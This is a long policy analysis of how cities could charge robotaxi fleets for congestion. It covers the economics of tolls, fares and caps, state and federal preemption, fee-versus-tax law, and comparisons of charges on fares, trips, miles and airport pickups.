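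Brueckner and Van Dender (2007), in *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports*, derived both results from one model. Two equal airlines that take each other's schedules as given should each pay half the cost of the delay. If one of them plans around the other's response, it should pay about three quarters. A large airline that faces many small ones should pay the full cost, as Daniel argued, if passengers see the airlines as interchangeable. If passengers prefer the large airline, its competitors replace only some of the flights it cuts, so its toll should be somewhat lower.

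The evidence is divided. Mayer and Sinai's 2003 study of more than 250 airports found modestly shorter delays where one airline dominated, as Brueckner's theory predicts. In *(When) Do hub airlines internalize their self-imposed congestion delays*, Daniel and Harback (2008) tested 27 large American airports and found restraint at only a few. Bilotkach and Lakew (2019) judge that the evidence overall leans toward Brueckner. Economists also disagree about how much harm it would do to charge every airline the full toll if Brueckner is right. Brueckner and Van Dender cite work by Morrison and Winston that found little harm. Daniel and Harback (2009), in *Pricing the major US hub airports*, call it "a costly mistake".

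The dispute hardly matters yet for robotaxis. *Congestion and incentives in the age of driverless fleets* (Boffa, Fedele and Iozzi, 2023) reports that ride-hailing made up about 15 percent of vehicle trips within San Francisco in 2016. If that is still roughly true, Waymo's tenth of the ride-hailing business is about 1.5 percent of trips, and the correction would lower a $2 toll to $1.97. Human drivers could also easily act like Daniel's small airlines, because some of them would move into any space that Waymo left on a busy street.

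In *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (2024), Toso, Parise and colleagues found a similar effect in a model of route choice. A central operator picks routes to minimize its own fleet's average travel time, while everyone else takes the quickest route. In some road networks, the fleet has no effect on total delay until it reaches a minimum share of traffic. Below that share, if the operator moves ten cars off a road, ten other drivers switch to it.

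An operator could instead program its cars to choose routes that take everyone's delay into account. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) shows that this could lower, raise or have no effect on the total cost of travel, depending on the roads. A promise to route cars this way is therefore a weak substitute for charging the operator.

The right charge changes if one company carries most travelers. In Boffa and colleagues' model, a monopoly fleet chooses how many cars to send down each of two lanes and charges more for the faster one. The company makes the gap in speed larger than it should be, because impatient passengers will pay more to avoid a very slow lane. When everyone travels with the fleet, the best policy combines a congestion tax with a subsidy, and the company might receive more than it pays. Independent drivers would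 pay an ordinary congestion toll for each lane.

Few city councils would vote to pay a monopoly for using the streets. They could address high fares through competition or fare regulation and use the road charge only for congestion. A discount for large fleets would also reduce revenue. Verhoef and Silva (2015), in *Dynamic Equilibrium at a Congestible Facility*, point out that the Mohring-Harwitz result no longer holds under such a discount. In the earlier example, a fleet with 400 trips would pay $480 and the other 600 drivers would pay $1,200, leaving the $2,000 road $320 short.

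### Coase's reply

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that Pigou's rule accounts for only one side of the harm. In one of his cases, a doctor built a consulting room beside a candy maker's noisy machinery. The noise harmed the doctor, but stopping the machines would harm the candy maker. If the two could bargain easily, they would stop the machines only when quiet was worth more to the doctor than the machines were to the candy maker, and the law would determine who had to pay whom.

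Suppose robotaxis stopping outside a train station delay bus passengers, and the delays cost $500 a day. The operator could pick people up on a side street instead, which would cost $300 a day in extra walking and lost business. Or the city could turn two parking spaces into a loading zone and lose $60 a day in meter revenue. A $500 charge would push the operator onto the side street, although the loading zone is much cheaper. An official should therefore ask whether someone else could avoid the problem at lower cost before setting a charge. In Deng and colleagues' case study of Hong Kong, expanding the curb space or the main road downtown cut total costs effectively, but expanding the highway leading there did not.

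The thousands of drivers who each lose a few seconds behind a robotaxi can't strike Coase's bargain, because they would never find each other, let alone agree on a price. But a city can negotiate for them, and it has only one or two operators to deal with.

A city could also pay the operator to run fewer cars. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) models such payments. The model's operator counts its fares but ignores the congestion it causes on other roads, so it seeks too many riders. A payment makes up for the income it loses by carrying fewer. Paying $2 for each trip an operator gives up creates the same incentive as charging $2 for each trip it makes. But the city would have to know how many trips the operator would otherwise have made, and the operator would have a strong incentive to exaggerate. The payments could also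 attract more fleets. A charge avoids both problems, so paying makes sense mainly where a city has no power to charge.

### A charge or a cap

A city can control a fleet by setting a price or a limit. If officials knew exactly what each mile was worth to passengers and what it cost everyone else, either would give the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when officials lack that information.

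Let b be how quickly the value of another mile falls as the fleet drives more, and d how quickly its marginal external cost rises. If the city's estimate of the value of a mile is off by an amount with variance σ², the average advantage of a charge over a limit on miles is

σ² × (b − d) / (2b²)

The charge is better when b is larger than d, and the limit is better when d is larger.

Suppose b is 10 cents for every thousand miles a day, and a mile turns out to be worth 20 cents more than the city expected. With a charge, the fleet drives 2,000 more miles a day than planned, while a limit holds it to the plan. On uncrowded streets, where d might be 2 cents, the fleet should ideally drive 1,667 more miles a day, so the charge wastes about $7 a day and the limit wastes $167. On streets close to gridlock, where d might be 40 cents, the fleet should ideally drive only 400 more miles a day, so the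 charge wastes $640 a day and the limit wastes $40.

A mileage charge therefore works better in most of a city on most days. A limit suits places where a few more cars would do a lot of harm, such as the streets around a stadium after a game or the entrance to a fire station.

A citywide fleet cap is much cruder than the limit in Weitzman's comparison because it restricts the number of cars rather than miles. An operator could keep each car on the road longer, and the cap would apply equally at three in the morning and at rush hour. It would also make rides scarce and raise fares, and the operator would keep the extra money unless the city auctioned the permits.

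*Regulating TNCs* (2019) compares a cap with a congestion charge on each trip for ride-hailing with human drivers. In its model, a cap hurt drivers because the company could fill the limited places with those willing to work for less. The charge reduced the number of cars and raised money for transit. Robotaxis have no drivers, but the company would still keep the gains under a cap, while a charge would raise public money.

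### Fares and road space

The examples so far have taken fares as given. *A bottleneck model with shared autonomous vehicles* (Satsukawa and Takayama, 2025) adds a driverless fleet to Vickrey's bottleneck model to examine how fares and traffic affect each other. Commuters choose between driving their own car and riding with the fleet. Riders mind the journey less because they can do other things on the way, and the fleet's cars take up less of the road because they can follow each other more closely. The operator has fixed costs for cars, depots and software, so its cost per rider falls as more people ride.

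The model compares three rules for the fare. Under marginal-cost pricing, the fare covers only the cost of carrying one more rider. Under average-cost pricing, it also covers a share of the fixed costs, so the operator breaks even. Under monopoly pricing, the operator charges the fare that maximizes its profit.

Suppose there are 1,200 commuters and the fleet's fixed costs are $1,600 a morning. Nobody will ride if the fare is $10 above running cost, and each one-cent reduction brings in one more rider. The model's formulas then give these results:

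| Fare rule | Fare above running cost | Riders | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | $0 | 1,000 | −$1,600 |
| Average cost | $2 | 800 | $0 |
| Monopoly | $5 | 500 | $900 |

Marginal-cost fares are best for commuters, but they leave a $1,600 deficit every morning that someone has to cover. Average-cost fares avoid the deficit and still attract far more riders than a monopoly's fares would.

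Average-cost pricing can drive away all of a service's riders if it is introduced too early. In the example, 200 riders would each have to pay $8 above running cost, the most that the two-hundredth rider will accept. If the service has fewer than 200 riders when the rule begins, some leave because the fare is too high, which raises the fare for the rest, and this repeats until nobody is left. Satsukawa and Takayama therefore suggest letting the operator set its own fares until the service has grown, and regulating them afterwards. The monopoly's 500 riders in the example are enough for the service to grow to 800 once the rule takes effect.

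More road capacity can make commuting worse under average-cost pricing. A wider road shortens the queue, which helps drivers more than riders, who mind waiting less. Some riders therefore go back to their own cars. The remaining riders must cover the same fixed costs, so the fare rises and more of them leave. Their own cars take up more road space, and the added congestion can outweigh the extra capacity.

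Suppose, as in Satsukawa and Takayama's illustration of the effect, that riders in the example mind travel time 70 percent as much as drivers do, and that a fleet car takes up 1 percent as much of the road as an ordinary car. Adding 10 percent to the road's capacity then reduces the number of riders from 800 to about 743, and raises each driver's cost of queuing and of arriving early or late from $13.60 to $14.07.

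The effect depends mostly on the 1 percent figure. With the other numbers unchanged, it disappears once a fleet car takes up more than about a tenth of the road space of an ordinary one. Today's robotaxis are full-sized cars that drive in ordinary traffic, so this result is no reason for a city to avoid improving a road.

The model's best policy combines marginal-cost fares with a congestion toll that varies by time, and fleet cars pay less in proportion to the road space they save. The revenue still covers the cost of the best-sized road, as Mohring and Harwitz found. But the model leaves out empty driving. A robotaxi that needed 20 percent less road space than an ordinary car but drove 1.8 miles for every passenger mile would use 44 percent more road space for the same journey. If the empty miles are also on crowded streets, the robotaxi should pay more for the trip than a private car.

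### Should robotaxis pay what other cars do not?

A robotaxi entering a crowded street delays the people behind it about as much as a human-driven car entering the same street at the same time would. Under Pigou's rule, both would pay the same for that mile, so operators can reasonably ask why a city would charge only the robotaxi.

A common answer is that a car without a driver is much cheaper to leave on the road. Market Urbanism points out that a moving car used to have a driver who was giving up valuable time, so cities could worry more about parked cars. An electric robotaxi that circles for an hour at 10 miles an hour uses perhaps a dollar's worth of electricity, while the downtown parking rates used earlier come to $5 to $8. Pitt (2019) describes a paper by Adam Millard-Ball of the University of California, Santa Cruz, on this incentive to circle rather than park. In its traffic simulation,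 4,000 driverless cars avoiding parking fees were enough to slow some streets to about one mile an hour.

Waymo's cars have not behaved that way so far, if the estimate that they are parked for more than half of their waiting time is right. The low cost of circling affects how many miles a robotaxi drives, not how much harm each mile does. A charge per mile would discourage circling in any car, with or without a driver.

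Some researchers think human drivers should pay more than autonomous cars. *Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2019) proposes tolls that differ by vehicle type, on the assumption that human drivers generally add more to congestion. Autonomous cars might follow each other closely and smooth out stop-and-go traffic. That would justify a discount for cars shown to do this, but the reasoning hardly applies to a robotaxi waiting in a traffic lane for a passenger.

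Charging every car the same amount per mile would still cost robotaxis more per passenger mile. Suppose the charge on a busy street is 50 cents a mile, to match the delay each car causes. By the Hunter College researchers' figures, Waymo drives 1.71 miles for each passenger mile, and Uber and Lyft drive 1.49. The charge for a passenger mile would then be about 86 cents in a robotaxi and 75 cents in ordinary ride-hailing, compared with 50 cents for people driving themselves. Operators would pay for the road their cars use and could lower their bills by cutting empty miles.

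For legal or political reasons, cities often can't charge everyone. If a city charges only robotaxis, the charge should be lower. Suppose that 70 percent of the passengers who give up robotaxis because of the charge switch to Uber or Lyft, which pay nothing, and that the rest walk or take a bus that was running anyway. Each passenger mile lost by robotaxis saves 86 cents of delay, but the added Uber and Lyft trips cause 70 percent of 75 cents, or about 53 cents. The net saving is about 33 cents, or 20 cents for each mile the robotaxi drives. Charging the full 50 cents a mile would push too many people into cars that cause nearly as much delay. The right charge depends heavily on the share of passengers who switch to Uber or Lyft.

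In the Eno Center for Transportation article, Abdelhalim argues for charging robotaxis first, partly because they are centrally managed and their operators already track and report mileage. That is a good reason, but it also applies to Uber and Lyft, whose apps record every trip. A city that charged those companies too could charge robotaxis close to the full cost, because passengers would have less reason to switch.

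A charge that applies only to fleets would miss privately owned driverless cars. An owner could send one home empty to avoid paying for parking, which would add a second trip to every commute. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) warns against treating fleets and private cars as the same, since their effects on congestion are likely to be quite different. A charge based on miles driven in crowded places could cover both without anyone having to predict which will cause more traffic.

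## Finding out which government may charge

A city may have no power to charge robotaxis, because American cities have only the powers that their state's constitution and laws give them, and the state can take most of those powers back. A higher government's law can bar a lower government from making its own, which is called preemption. Before designing a charge, an official has to check the state's laws on autonomous vehicles and ride-hailing, and its limits on local taxes.

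### Vehicles, licenses and streets

Traditionally, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards, states handle licensing and local governments control the streets. That division dates from a time when every car had a driver. In a robotaxi the software is both equipment and driver, so it is less clear which government is in charge. Axios cites a New Jersey bill that would require autonomous vehicles to carry cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor, which would effectively ban Tesla's camera-only cars. States cannot set their own standard for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard already covers, but none covers self-driving sensors yet, so New Jersey may be free to require them.

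A charge for road use mostly avoids this problem, because it does not affect how a car is built or how it drives. The main federal limit is that states generally need federal permission to toll existing free lanes on interstate highways. State law usually determines whether a city can charge for the use of city streets.

### Three legal situations

NACTO's guide for city officials describes three situations. In one, full preemption, cities may not regulate any part of robotaxi service, as in Florida and Texas. Florida's statute explicitly bars local taxes and fees on autonomous vehicles, with an exception for airports and seaports. The Texas statute bars cities from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on how the vehicles operate but does not mention taxes. A Texas city could argue that a tax on rides is not a regulation, but that would be risky because the state's 2017 ride-hailing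 law treats local taxes as a form of regulation and forbids them, and a court might read the robotaxi law the same way.

California is NACTO's example of state-led permitting. The Department of Motor Vehicles approves driverless cars for public roads, the CPUC licenses companies to carry passengers in them, and cities issue no permits of their own. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, contrasts these special rules with those of Arizona, which applied its existing ride-hailing rules to robotaxis. A robotaxi that legally counts as ride-hailing may already owe a city's ride-hailing fee, or may fall under a state ban on such fees.

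In the third situation, which covers Illinois and Washington, NACTO expected the state to write rules giving cities some authority. Axios lists both states among seven where autonomous vehicle bills have failed. Without a state law, cities keep their existing general powers, and some, including Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans, have begun drafting their own ordinances. If a city introduces a charge under its general powers, borrowing against the revenue is risky because the legislature could later abolish the charge.

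### San Francisco's power to tax rides

San Francisco cannot refuse a robotaxi company permission to operate, but it can tax the company's rides. A state law that took effect in 2019 gave it this power (Public.Law, *Public Utilities Code section 5446*). The city may tax rides that start within its borders at up to 3.25 percent of the fare, or up to 1.5 percent if the passenger asks to share the ride. The law covers autonomous vehicles no matter who takes the booking. The city may set a lower rate for zero-emission cars and must spend the money on transportation. Voters have to approve the tax, which must end by November 5, 2045.

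San Francisco's grant applies "notwithstanding any other law", which matters because section 9400.8 of the California Vehicle Code forbids cities to charge for the privilege of using their streets, apart from permits for oversized loads and a few charges that existed before June 1989. A California city that billed robotaxis by the mile would probably violate that section. A tax on fares is legally safer because it applies to a sale. Berkeley voters approved a tax on ride-hailing trips in 2020, although the city had no grant like San Francisco's.

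San Francisco's power is also limited to fares and does not cover empty miles, waiting time or stops at the curb. A mileage charge set higher on crowded streets, as Pigou's rule suggests, would need a new state law.

### Oregon's HB 4085

Oregon considered another way of separating charges from regulation. House Bill 4085, introduced for the short session in early 2026, would have created a state permit program and removed most of cities' power to regulate robotaxis. It required no new fees, but it would have let cities that already charged ride-hailing companies charge robotaxi companies too, according to BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote*.

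Portland already collects a fee on Uber and Lyft rides, so it could have charged Waymo. A smaller city with no such fee would have had to charge Uber and Lyft before it could charge Waymo. This condition makes economic sense because a charge on robotaxis alone pushes some passengers into ride-hailing cars.

The League of Oregon Cities wanted the bill to require a road fee because cities get no gasoline tax revenue from electric robotaxis. Portland opposed the bill and asked lawmakers to wait until 2027. The official record of the first hearing lists 60 people against the bill and 14 in favor. The bill did not become law, and Axios lists Oregon among the states where such bills failed.

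### When a fee is legally a tax

A city with the power to charge must still decide whether its charge is a fee or a tax, and a court may reject the name the city chooses. In 1995, the Washington Supreme Court struck down a monthly charge that Seattle had imposed on households to maintain its streets. Seattle called it a utility charge, but the court found that it was a tax that the state constitution did not allow.

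California is especially strict about which charges count as fees rather than taxes. In 1997, its highest court let the state charge paint makers and other companies for a program that screened children for lead poisoning. The court treated the charge as a fee because it made companies pay for harm their products had helped to cause. Business groups objected that almost any tax could be defended this way, and in 2010 voters approved Proposition 26, which classifies government charges as taxes unless they fit a short list of exceptions.

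One exception covers the reasonable cost of permits and inspections. Others cover the reasonable cost of services and benefits that the city provides to the payer. The city must prove that it charges no more than its costs and divides them fairly among those who pay.

Suppose a city spends $500,000 a year on permits and inspections for a robotaxi fleet, and the fleet causes $2 million worth of delay to other people. A regulatory fee could recover the $500,000 but none of the $2 million, because other travelers bear the cost of the delay, not the city. Pigou's charge is based on that cost to others, so in California it would usually be a tax.

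A California city that wants to collect more than its costs therefore has to get voters' approval. A tax for general purposes needs a simple majority, while a tax that the city council proposes for a particular purpose needs two thirds. San Francisco's tax needed two thirds because state law reserves the money for transportation, and it passed in November 2019 with just under 68 percent of the vote.

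Proposition 26 also has an exception for charges to use government property, and its wording does not limit those charges to the government's costs. This is why a city can charge more for metered parking than the meters cost to run. For a robotaxi fleet, the price of waiting at the curb may be easier to raise than any other charge.

### Who should decide

In September 2026, the San Diego City Council unanimously urged state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Two councilmembers, Sean Elo-Rivera and Marni von Wilpert, had campaigned on the issue with transportation workers and labor leaders (KPBS, *San Diego City Councilmembers want to slow down rollout of autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Local officials renewed the call in November after a ban on Waymo using California freeways and an incident at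 a San Diego trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

The resolution is a request and changes no law. Even if the state agreed to it, San Diego would probably need separate permission to charge by the mile, because the ban on charging for street use would still apply.

On July 28, after Waymo cars had added to traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctioned in a power outage, San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie backed a federal bill by Representative Kevin Mullin. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that Lurie had earlier promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city's economy. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the bill would set standard procedures for autonomous vehicles that encounter emergency crews at fires, crashes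 and road closures. The bill does not deal with charges. The city's transit and public safety officials also supported it, which fits NACTO's advice that police and fire chiefs often argue for local control more persuasively than transportation officials do.

Companies want one set of rules for the whole country. Tesla praised the main federal bill for creating "a clear national framework", in a statement quoted in Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California*. Companies usually complain that state and local laws differ from place to place. Los Angeles County alone has 88 cities, and a robotaxi might cross several on one trip.

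This argument is strong for equipment, since a company can't change a car's sensors at every city limit. It is much weaker for charges, because the operator's software already records where each trip starts and ends and can apply a different rate in each city. Paperwork could still be a burden, especially for a small operator. The state could reduce it by collecting the charges through a single return and passing each city its share, as many states do with local sales taxes.

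Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency until 2024, made the cities' case to Oregon lawmakers. He described robotaxis picking people up in bike lanes and driving through work zones, and later told BikePortland that San Francisco received no data from Waymo. These are good reasons for a city to have power over its streets, but a state could fix the lack of data by sharing what it collects with cities.

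Timing is another reason to let cities charge. *Regulating Robotaxis* argues that imposing burdens on a few fleet owners is politically easier than imposing them on tens of millions of motorists, but will become harder once robotaxis are popular. If a state bars local charges while the fleets are small, those charges may be difficult to introduce later.

### The bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a law on robotaxis, and neither of the two main House bills contains a ban on local charges.

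The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, matters more for robotaxis. It would require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that their driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Once a manufacturer had done so, states and cities could not prohibit it from selling the vehicle or introducing it into interstate commerce, "in whole or in part". Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, wrote that an earlier draft would "slice that patchwork to tatters", quoted in FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*.

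The version that Latta introduced would leave cities more power than that suggests. It expressly protects state and local authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration and "congestion management", and has no clause on local taxes or fees. A tax of a few percent on fares would not prohibit anyone from selling a car. An operator might argue that a very high charge amounts to a partial ban, but a city that based the charge on measured traffic delay could rely on the protection for congestion management. A fleet cap would be easier to challenge, since its purpose is to keep some cars off the road.

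The bill would also stop states from requiring manufacturers to report serious crashes to them. Manufacturers would instead report these crashes to a federal database, along with their total autonomous miles each quarter and the miles driven in paid service. That could give the public its first mileage figures for companies that now disclose little, but cities could not tell from a company-wide total how much of the driving took place on their streets.

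A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had worked on it with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Other opponents objected to the limits on state and local power and to weak data reporting. Latta and Dingell had introduced similar bills in 2017, 2020 and 2021, but none became law. An industry group that represents Waymo supported the 2026 bill and unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

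The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would provide $580 billion for highways and transit over five years. The House transportation committee approved it 62 to 2 in May (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Its rules on autonomous driving cover only commercial motor vehicles. In federal law these are mainly vehicles over 10,000 pounds or built to carry more than eight people for pay, so Waymo's five-seat Jaguars would not qualify.

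The full House never voted on the bill, despite that article's headline, and is unlikely to do so before the new Congress begins in January, according to Davis (2026) in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. Unfinished bills then expire, and sponsors must reintroduce them. Rick Larsen, the Democrat who is likely to lead the committee, wants to begin with the BUILD Act, while Davis wants to start afresh. Existing highway programs run only until December 11, according to Obando (2026) in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, so Congress needs at least another extension. A city planning a charge for 2027 should check any new bill for the words "tax" and "fee", because a single added sentence could ban local charges.

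### What a preempted city can still do

A city that cannot make special rules for robotaxis can often apply rules that cover every vehicle. It can raise meter prices downtown, shorten the time limit at the curb or turn parking spaces into loading zones. NACTO advises cities to look for such rules before assuming that they can do nothing. A general rule also affects residents, so a council may be reluctant to double the price of parking just to collect more from a few hundred robotaxis.

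A city that owns an airport can also charge for access to its terminals, and Florida's ban on local charges leaves this power in place. In 2020, the Arizona Supreme Court upheld Phoenix's airport fees on ride-hailing trips, although voters had amended the state constitution in 2018 to ban new taxes on services. Airport fees apply only to airport trips, however, and do nothing about downtown congestion.

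Cities can also use their power to approve or reject depots. NACTO warns that depots can add traffic to local streets and make noise at night. In Santa Monica, neighbors complained about beeping and flashing lights at two Waymo charging lots. The city ordered the lots to stop operating overnight, and Waymo sued in December 2025.

A city can attach conditions, including payments, to its approval of a depot, but the Supreme Court has held that the US Constitution requires such conditions to be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. In 2024 the court held that these limits also apply to fees set by legislation. The case concerned a $23,420 traffic fee that a California county had charged a man who wanted to put a manufactured home on his land.

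Suppose a depot houses 200 robotaxis and each makes three round trips a day. That adds 1,200 daily trips through the nearest intersection. If the intersection needs a $600,000 traffic signal and the depot accounts for a quarter of the traffic there, the city could reasonably ask the operator for $150,000. It could not use the depot permit to charge the operator for citywide congestion.

State law can weaken this power too. California requires cities to approve ordinary electric vehicle charging stations unless they would harm health or safety, though a depot where a company also stores and cleans its fleet may still need zoning approval. If a city refuses every depot, the operator can build one in the next town. Its cars would then drive farther without passengers to reach their pickups, adding traffic to the streets the city wanted to protect.

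### Local consent in Britain and China

Britain gives local authorities a veto over robotaxi services. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants to run a driverless service resembling a taxi can apply for a national permit, but it also needs consent from each area's taxi licensing body, which in London is Transport for London. The act does not let these bodies tax the rides. London can still charge robotaxis through its congestion charge, which applies to most cars in the center under a separate law from 1999. Most British councils have no such scheme, so they can refuse a robotaxi service but not tax it, the opposite of San Francisco's position.

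In China, city governments issue permits within a national framework. Companies usually progress in stages, from tests with a safety driver to paid rides with nobody at the wheel, and the city can decide how many cars may operate and on which streets. Only national law can create a tax, so a city that wanted to charge robotaxis for the delay they cause would have to do it through permit conditions or parking prices.

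## Choosing what to charge robotaxis for

A city with the power to charge robotaxis has to decide whether to base its charges on fares, trips, miles, vehicles, entry to a crowded area or airport pickups. The choice matters even when two charges would raise the same amount, because an operator will try to reduce whatever the city charges for. An operator can lower a tax on fares by charging passengers less, but to lower a tax on miles it has to drive less.

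### Fares

San Francisco charges the highest rates that state law allows, 3.25 percent of the fare, or 1.5 percent for shared rides. Until the end of 2024, rides in zero-emission vehicles, including all of Waymo's electric cars, also qualified for the lower rate. The San Francisco Treasurer's *Traffic Congestion Mitigation Tax (TCM)* confirms that this discount has ended, but some descriptions of the tax still list it, including one from the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The end of the discount raised the tax on a $15 Waymo ride from 23 cents to 49 cents.

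Whoever takes the booking files a return and pays the city each month. Waymo pays for rides booked in its own app, but Uber would pay for a robotaxi ride booked through Uber. The taxable fare includes a share of any subscription, so an operator can't avoid the tax by selling monthly passes. If a ride ends outside the city, the tax applies only to the share of the fare that matches the distance driven inside it. A company can instead treat half the fare as taxable, as long as it does so for every such ride that month. The city doesn't tax rides that start outside San Francisco, even if they end downtown at rush hour.

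Nevada charges a 3 percent tax on the whole fare, including booking fees and credit card charges, under the Nevada Legislature's *Taxes on Passenger Carriers* (2026). The legislature extended the tax to robotaxis in 2017. Taxis and ride-hailing companies pay the same rate, so the tax gives passengers no reason to prefer one over another.

A fare tax is easy to run because the company already records every fare, and an auditor can compare its tax returns with its receipts. The tax also rises when the operator raises its prices at busy times. If a $15 ride costs $30 in the evening rush, San Francisco collects 98 cents instead of 49. The tax tracks congestion only loosely, though, because prices also jump when a concert ends at midnight and the roads are nearly empty.

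The main weakness of a fare tax is that it doesn't charge for empty miles. Suppose two robotaxis each carry a passenger 5 miles for $15. One drives a mile to the pickup, while the other circles for 40 minutes beforehand and covers 8 miles. San Francisco's tax is 49 cents on either trip, or about 8 cents for each mile the first car drives and less than 4 cents for each mile the second one drives. Raising the rate wouldn't solve this. At 10 percent, the tax on each trip would be $1.50, and the operator would still save no tax by having the second car circle less.

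A fare tax raises no money from free rides. Zoox's rides were free when it opened its Las Vegas service in September 2025, so it owed no tax under Nevada's 3 percent charge on fares, however far its cars drove.

### Trips

A city can instead charge a flat amount for each ride. Berkeley, for example, taxes ordinary ride-hailing trips at 50 cents each. The company only has to count its trips, and the charge stays the same even if it changes its prices or gives rides away.

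A trip fee suits the costs of stopping at the curb, since every ride involves a pickup and a drop-off, whatever its length. A city could charge more on blocks where stopped cars hold up buses. The fee discourages cheap, short rides the most, because 50 cents adds 10 percent to a $5 fare but only 1 percent to a $50 fare. That could be useful if many short robotaxi rides replace walking or the bus.

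Like a fare tax, a trip fee doesn't cover empty driving. It also doesn't vary with distance, so an operator pays the same for a trip around the corner as for one across the city.

### Miles

A mileage charge covers all of a fleet's driving, with or without a passenger. The Eno Center for Transportation favors one for commercial fleets because it would replace the gasoline tax with a charge proportional to use and discourage cruising between rides. The effect on cruising could be substantial because an empty mile costs so little. At the earlier estimate of a dollar an hour for electricity, a robotaxi circling at 10 miles an hour spends about 10 cents a mile. A charge of 7.5 cents a mile would raise that by three quarters.

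A mileage charge does not cover waiting, so it encourages an operator to leave its cars at the curb. If the curb is free, the city gets less traffic but has fewer parking spaces for everyone else. A city that introduces a mileage charge should therefore also charge for curb space.

A single rate will be too high on empty streets at night and may be far too low downtown at rush hour, so a city should vary the rate by time and place.

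The tax return depends on the operator's own records, so the city needs a way to check them. It could compare the reported miles with the odometers of a sample of cars. It also has to separate the miles driven inside the city from those driven elsewhere. Odometers don't record where a car was driven, so the city could use location records for this, but they are more sensitive, and companies are less willing to hand them over.

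### Vehicles

A fee for each car is the simplest to collect, because the city only needs a list of the cars on the permit. It discourages an operator from adding cars but not from driving the ones it has. A $750 fee spread over three years comes to about half a cent a mile for a robotaxi that drives 46,675 miles a year, Waymo's California average, and about one cent a mile for a robotaxi that drives half as far.

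That difference is fine if the fee pays for inspecting the cars, since an inspection costs about the same however far the car has gone, but it makes little sense if the fee is a charge for congestion.

### Entry to a crowded zone

London's congestion charge, which would cover robotaxis, has been £18 a day since January 2026. A 25% discount for electric cars with automatic payment reduces it to £13.50. Cameras read the license plates, so the city doesn't need any data from the operator.

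A daily charge discourages entering the zone but not driving around inside it. A robotaxi that made 30 trips in central London in a day would pay 45 pence a trip, while one that entered once to drop off a passenger would pay £13.50 for that trip. The operator would save money by keeping some cars in the zone all day, even when they had no passengers.

New York charges a private car $9 once a day to enter the busiest part of Manhattan during peak hours, while Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50 for each trip to, from, within or through the zone. If the city applied the ride-hailing rule to robotaxis, a fleet would pay more as it carried more people, but an empty car could circle in the zone for free. A charge for each mile driven inside the zone would apply to both empty and occupied cars. It could still lead cars to wait just outside the boundary, so the city would need to monitor the streets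 there.

### Airport pickups

San Francisco International Airport let Waymo begin paid service for selected passengers on January 29, 2026 (SFO 2026). Waymo (2025) told the state regulator that it operates there under the airport's commercial ground transportation permit.

Morgan (2025) explains in *Pickup Fee Increases to $6.00 Starting July 1st* that the airport has to recover what it spends on ground transportation from the companies that provide it. In July 2025 the airport raised the taxi pickup fee from $5.50 to $6 and planned similar increases for other services. A $6 fee is 40 percent of a $15 fare, far more than any city in this section takes from a ride.

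Airports also have a practical way to collect the money. San José Airport's *Autonomous Vehicle Operators* (2023) requires each company to build a "geofence", a virtual boundary around the airport, into its software. The software reports the time, coordinates and car for every pickup and drop-off, and the operator pays monthly. If the system misses trips on a given day, the airport bills for an average day, so an operator usually gains little from missing data. The airport also audits the records. San Francisco's airport also required tracking data through a geofence when it let Waymo map its roads, according to the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie gives Waymo green light to map roadways*. A city could use the same method for a downtown zone.

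San José's permit limits empty driving by banning robotaxis from circling the airport's roads while they wait for a trip. They may also wait no longer than 10 minutes at a pickup point. A ban on circling is workable on a few roads that the airport watches closely, but across a whole city it would be hard to tell a circling car from one on its way to a customer.

Los Angeles International Airport is using its fees to move traffic away from the terminals. Travel Tomorrow reports that its board voted to raise the ride-hailing charge in summer 2026 from about $4 a trip to $12 for trips that start or end at the terminals and $6 for other airport trips. The vote came as the airport prepared to open a new train, SkyLink. All types of commercial operator face the same rates, so a robotaxi company would presumably pay them too. A passenger who chooses the cheaper stop and takes the train saves up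 to $6 and keeps a car out of the most crowded part of the airport.

### One ride under each charge

Suppose a robotaxi carries a passenger 5 miles for $15. Waymo's California cars drive about 1.8 miles for each passenger mile, so the car would also drive about 4 miles without a passenger. The table shows what the operator would owe if a charge covered only the 5 passenger miles, and if it covered the empty miles too. The District of Columbia's two mileage rates come from a 2026 bill that failed, while its 6 percent tax on ride-hailing is in force.

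| Charge | Passenger miles only | With 4 empty miles |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, shared ride (1.5% of fare) | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| San Francisco, other ride (3.25% of fare) | $0.49 | $0.49 |
| Nevada (3% of fare) | $0.45 | $0.45 |
| Flat trip fee of 50 cents | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| D.C. revised bill (7.5 cents a mile) | $0.38 | $0.68 |
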